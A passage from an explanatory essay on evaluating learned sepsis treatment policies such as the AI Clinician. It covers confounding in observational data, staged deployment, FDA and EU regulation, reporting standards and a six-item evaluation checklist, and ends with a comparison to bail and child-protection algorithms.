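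Sepsis research gives reason for caution about large observational effects. Marik, Khangoora and colleagues (2017) reported mortality of 8.5% in 47 patients given vitamin C, hydrocortisone and thiamine, against 40.4% in 47 earlier patients. Their study was a simple before-and-after comparison, not an emulation of a trial. In a later trial of vitamin C alone, Lamontagne, Masse and colleagues (2022) found that death or lasting organ dysfunction was more common with the vitamin (44.5%) than without it (38.5%).

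Emulation helps less with a whole learned policy. If the strategy is "follow the policy at every four-hour step", the analyst must drop patients when their doctors depart from it and give more weight to those who remain. These weights serve the same purpose as importance sampling weights and become unstable for the same reason. The third step of the protocol still requires sequential ignorability.

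Restricting the method to small changes limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't guarantee the right answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, never giving the drug seems to prevent 78 deaths but actually causes 42. If a hospital instead withdrew the drug from a random tenth of the patients who now get it, the estimate from the records would be 7.8 fewer deaths, while the true effect would be 4.2 more. An emulation could reasonably support a change to one decision on which doctors already disagree, if the result holds under a plausible amount of hidden confounding and the hospital can reverse the change. Repeated dosing in septic shock doesn't meet these conditions.

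### Evidence in stages

The AI Clinician team has taken a staged approach. A full sequence would first run the system alongside doctors without showing them its advice, then show them advice limited to treatments they already use, and then test the system in a randomised trial. Each stage is meant to catch failures before they can hurt many patients.

Silent running is a good way to find missing data feeds, laboratory results that arrive too late to use, and advice that no doctor would follow. It can't show whether the advice saves lives, because every patient still gets the treatment their doctors choose. Even after a year of silent running, any estimate of the policy's value is still an off-policy estimate, based on newer data.

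But shadow mode lets researchers ask doctors, at the moment of decision, how ill the patient looks and why they chose the dose, which they can't do with old records. They can then use the answers to test for confounding and add them to the data. This seems to be the best reason to spend time in shadow mode.

The next stage, which limits advice to common treatments, deals with poor overlap but not with hidden severity. The researchers could learn more from this stage if the system showed one of two common options at random when it rated them as nearly equal. That random choice would serve as an instrumental variable.

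The objection to staging is that the early stages are cheap compared with the final trial. A hospital that has run a system smoothly for two years may consider it proven, even though no stage so far has tested its effect on survival. Developers can guard against this by committing to the trial, and specifying which results would stop the project, before the first stage begins.

### The doctor as safeguard

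The most permissive position has some support in American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't rely primarily on them. The premise is that a doctor will recognise and reject bad advice.

Experiments offer partial support. Physicians in a simulated ward rejected most of the extreme doses. In the 2026 experiment with written cases, poor advice did not worsen physicians' decisions on average, but they adopted poor recommendations about as readily as good ones.

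A doctor also has trouble correcting for a cause that is missing from the algorithm's data. If a patient looks grey and the system advises against a vasopressor, the doctor may not know whether that advice already accounts for the patient's appearance. In the 1,000-patient example, the faulty policy withholds the drug from everyone. Suppose doctors overrule it for half of the severely ill patients they would otherwise have treated, and follow it for all the rest. Then 280 patients die, compared with 258 under current care and 300 if doctors always followed the policy, so overruling it prevents nearly half of the additional deaths.

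Explanations may not help much in judging a policy. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the language model writes its rationale only after the system has chosen a treatment. This keeps the wording from influencing the dose, but a doctor may then read a persuasive account that played no part in the choice.

### What regulators require

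The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current view in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians would discuss when making a decision.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
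- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA would very likely consider a sepsis dosing policy a device. It considers doctors unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. It also warns that urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Its list of devices includes sepsis alarms and software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration.

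Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt from FDA review. In January 2026, the FDA also relaxed enforcement for some software that recommends a single treatment, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). A developer might therefore be able to offer a learned fluid policy as a daily list of options without FDA review, even though the list would depend on the same causal inference.

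For exempt software, the FDA recommends describing the data and the validation studies, and using inputs that "do not omit material information". That phrase nearly addresses unrecorded causes, but the guidance is not binding, and the FDA doesn't ask developers to estimate how much an omitted cause could change the software's recommendation.

Medical devices need a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Effectiveness is a causal claim, yet FDA rules accept several kinds of evidence for it, from well-controlled investigations to documented case histories. Many devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without a new clinical trial. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) that the FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January.

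Developers can get FDA approval in advance for later updates to a model. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), they submit a plan that describes the changes, how they will develop and validate them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission each time. This partly addresses the complaint that models change faster than regulators can review them. For a learned policy, the validation method is crucial because, if the plan relied on off-policy evaluation, each update could pass with the same bias from unobserved confounding.

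European law comes closer to requiring causal evidence. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software in its highest-risk class if the treatment decisions it informs could cause death. Manufacturers of such software must normally carry out a clinical investigation, though the regulation does not require random assignment. They must also show a clinical benefit, which the law defines as a positive impact on a person's health.

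The AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs an outside conformity assessment, which would include a sepsis policy in the highest class. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. A device model already on the market before that date need not meet them until its design changes significantly.

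Under the AI Act, training data should also be as complete as possible for the system's purpose. A strict reader could take this to cover the reasons behind doctors' decisions, but no provision requires an estimate of hidden confounding. Accuracy also has no obvious meaning for a treatment policy. A developer can check a prediction of death against the patient's actual outcome, but the records don't show what would have happened under a different dose.

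The overlap between the two laws may shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties. A separate reform would make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027. The industry body MedTech Europe, in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, argues that device law already makes developers demonstrate clinical validity and monitor their products after sale. Those requirements may be enough for cancer-detection software, its example, but for a dosing policy, moving duties from one law to the other would not close the gap over unrecorded causes.

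### What reporting standards add

Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose but don't set how much evidence a hospital needs. TARGET, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025), has 21 items for studies that emulate a trial. Researchers must specify the target trial, state the causal effect they want to estimate and the assumptions behind it, and report how sensitive the result is to those assumptions. Of the three standards relevant here, TARGET deals most directly with hidden confounding, but a study that fully complies with it can still reach the wrong conclusion.

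DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), covers early, small-scale use of decision support with real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones, on topics such as safety, errors and how people use the system. Studies at this stage usually test whether a system is safe and usable enough for a larger trial, so the standard doesn't require proof of benefit.

CONSORT-AI, by Xiaoxuan Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), adds 14 items to the usual standard for reporting randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor or missing inputs, and how people interacted with the output. The causal evidence in these trials comes from the randomisation, and the standard lets readers tell what the investigators randomised.

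### A checklist, applied to the AI Clinician

Neither the regulators nor the reporting standards give hospitals a direct way to check a learned policy for hidden confounding, but a short checklist can at least expose the most common gaps.

The first check is whether the developers asked doctors what facts they base treatment on and listed those the algorithm never receives. The list should include facts lost in summarising as well as facts nobody recorded. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves when different patient histories can safely be merged into one. For every treatment that matters, the policy's probability of choosing it divided by the doctors' probability must be the same in each history. If doctors leave 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones untreated, a policy of never treating has ratios of 5 and 1.25. Merging the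 two groups can then leave the policy's survival rate uncertain by as much as 60 percentage points, however many patients the data include.

The second check is whether every measurement in the state came before the treatment decision and was available to the doctor. The third is the effective sample size, reported with how ill the most heavily weighted patients were and how long they stayed.

For the fourth, researchers should run their whole evaluation on obviously bad policies. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes a policy that picks treatments at random and uses it as a lower bound on performance. The comparison is useful, but the lower bound is unreliable because random policies have beaten learned ones under some evaluation methods. A policy of never treating is a harder test in sepsis, because confounding by indication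 makes it look better than it is.

A policy's score can depend on an arbitrary assumption about treatments that doctors rarely gave. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined this problem in the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. A random policy scores 0.78 if these treatments are assumed to have average results, but 0.01 if they are assumed to lead to death. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for each policy and counting one policy as better than another only when its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Only 6.6% of comparisons involving rare treatments passed this test without a further assumption that those treatments have no hidden benefit.

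The fifth check is a reported Γ, the amount of hidden confounding at which the policy stops looking better than current care. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example of such reporting from a sepsis simulator, where the main estimate of a policy's value fell from 0.53 to 0.52 to 0.34 as a similar parameter rose from 1 to 2 to 4. Readers can use these estimates to judge roughly how much confounding the result could tolerate. The last check is evidence from patients treated after the policy was finished.

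| Check | The AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Causes listed with clinicians | No published list. The team guessed at one unrecorded cause, the decision to stop treatment, and excluded those patients. |
| Event order | Partly checked. The team delayed slow laboratory results in the test data, after training on the early ones. |
| Effective sample size | Not reported for the chosen policy. |
| Absurd policies | Tested, with a bad result. Never treating scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. |
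| Reported Γ | None. |
| Prospective evidence | A shadow-mode study and a planned observational study, but no known randomised trial. |

The AI Clinician doesn't fully pass any of the six checks, though some were uncommon in 2018. Outsiders could still fill several gaps, because the code is public and MIMIC-III is open to researchers. Computing the weights and describing the patients who receive them would take very little work.

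A large trial in which patients did better with the advice, the last check, would outweigh a failure on any of the first five, because those concern only what can be inferred from old records. Passing all five would justify a trial but would not replace it.

### Bail and child protection

Courts and child welfare agencies face the same problem when they learn from their past decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied New York judges, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail. The records show whether released defendants committed new crimes but not what jailed defendants would have done, and judges may have acted on things the files omit, such as a defendant's manner in court. The study partly addressed this by comparing lenient and strict judges with similar caseloads, much as a medical study might compare doctors on a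 rota. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Bail is simpler than sepsis in one respect, since it usually involves one main decision rather than a new dose every few hours. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) draws the comparison with medicine explicitly and applies it to child welfare screening. If an investigation leads to help that protects a child, the record shows a good outcome, and an algorithm may wrongly learn that similar children are safe without help.
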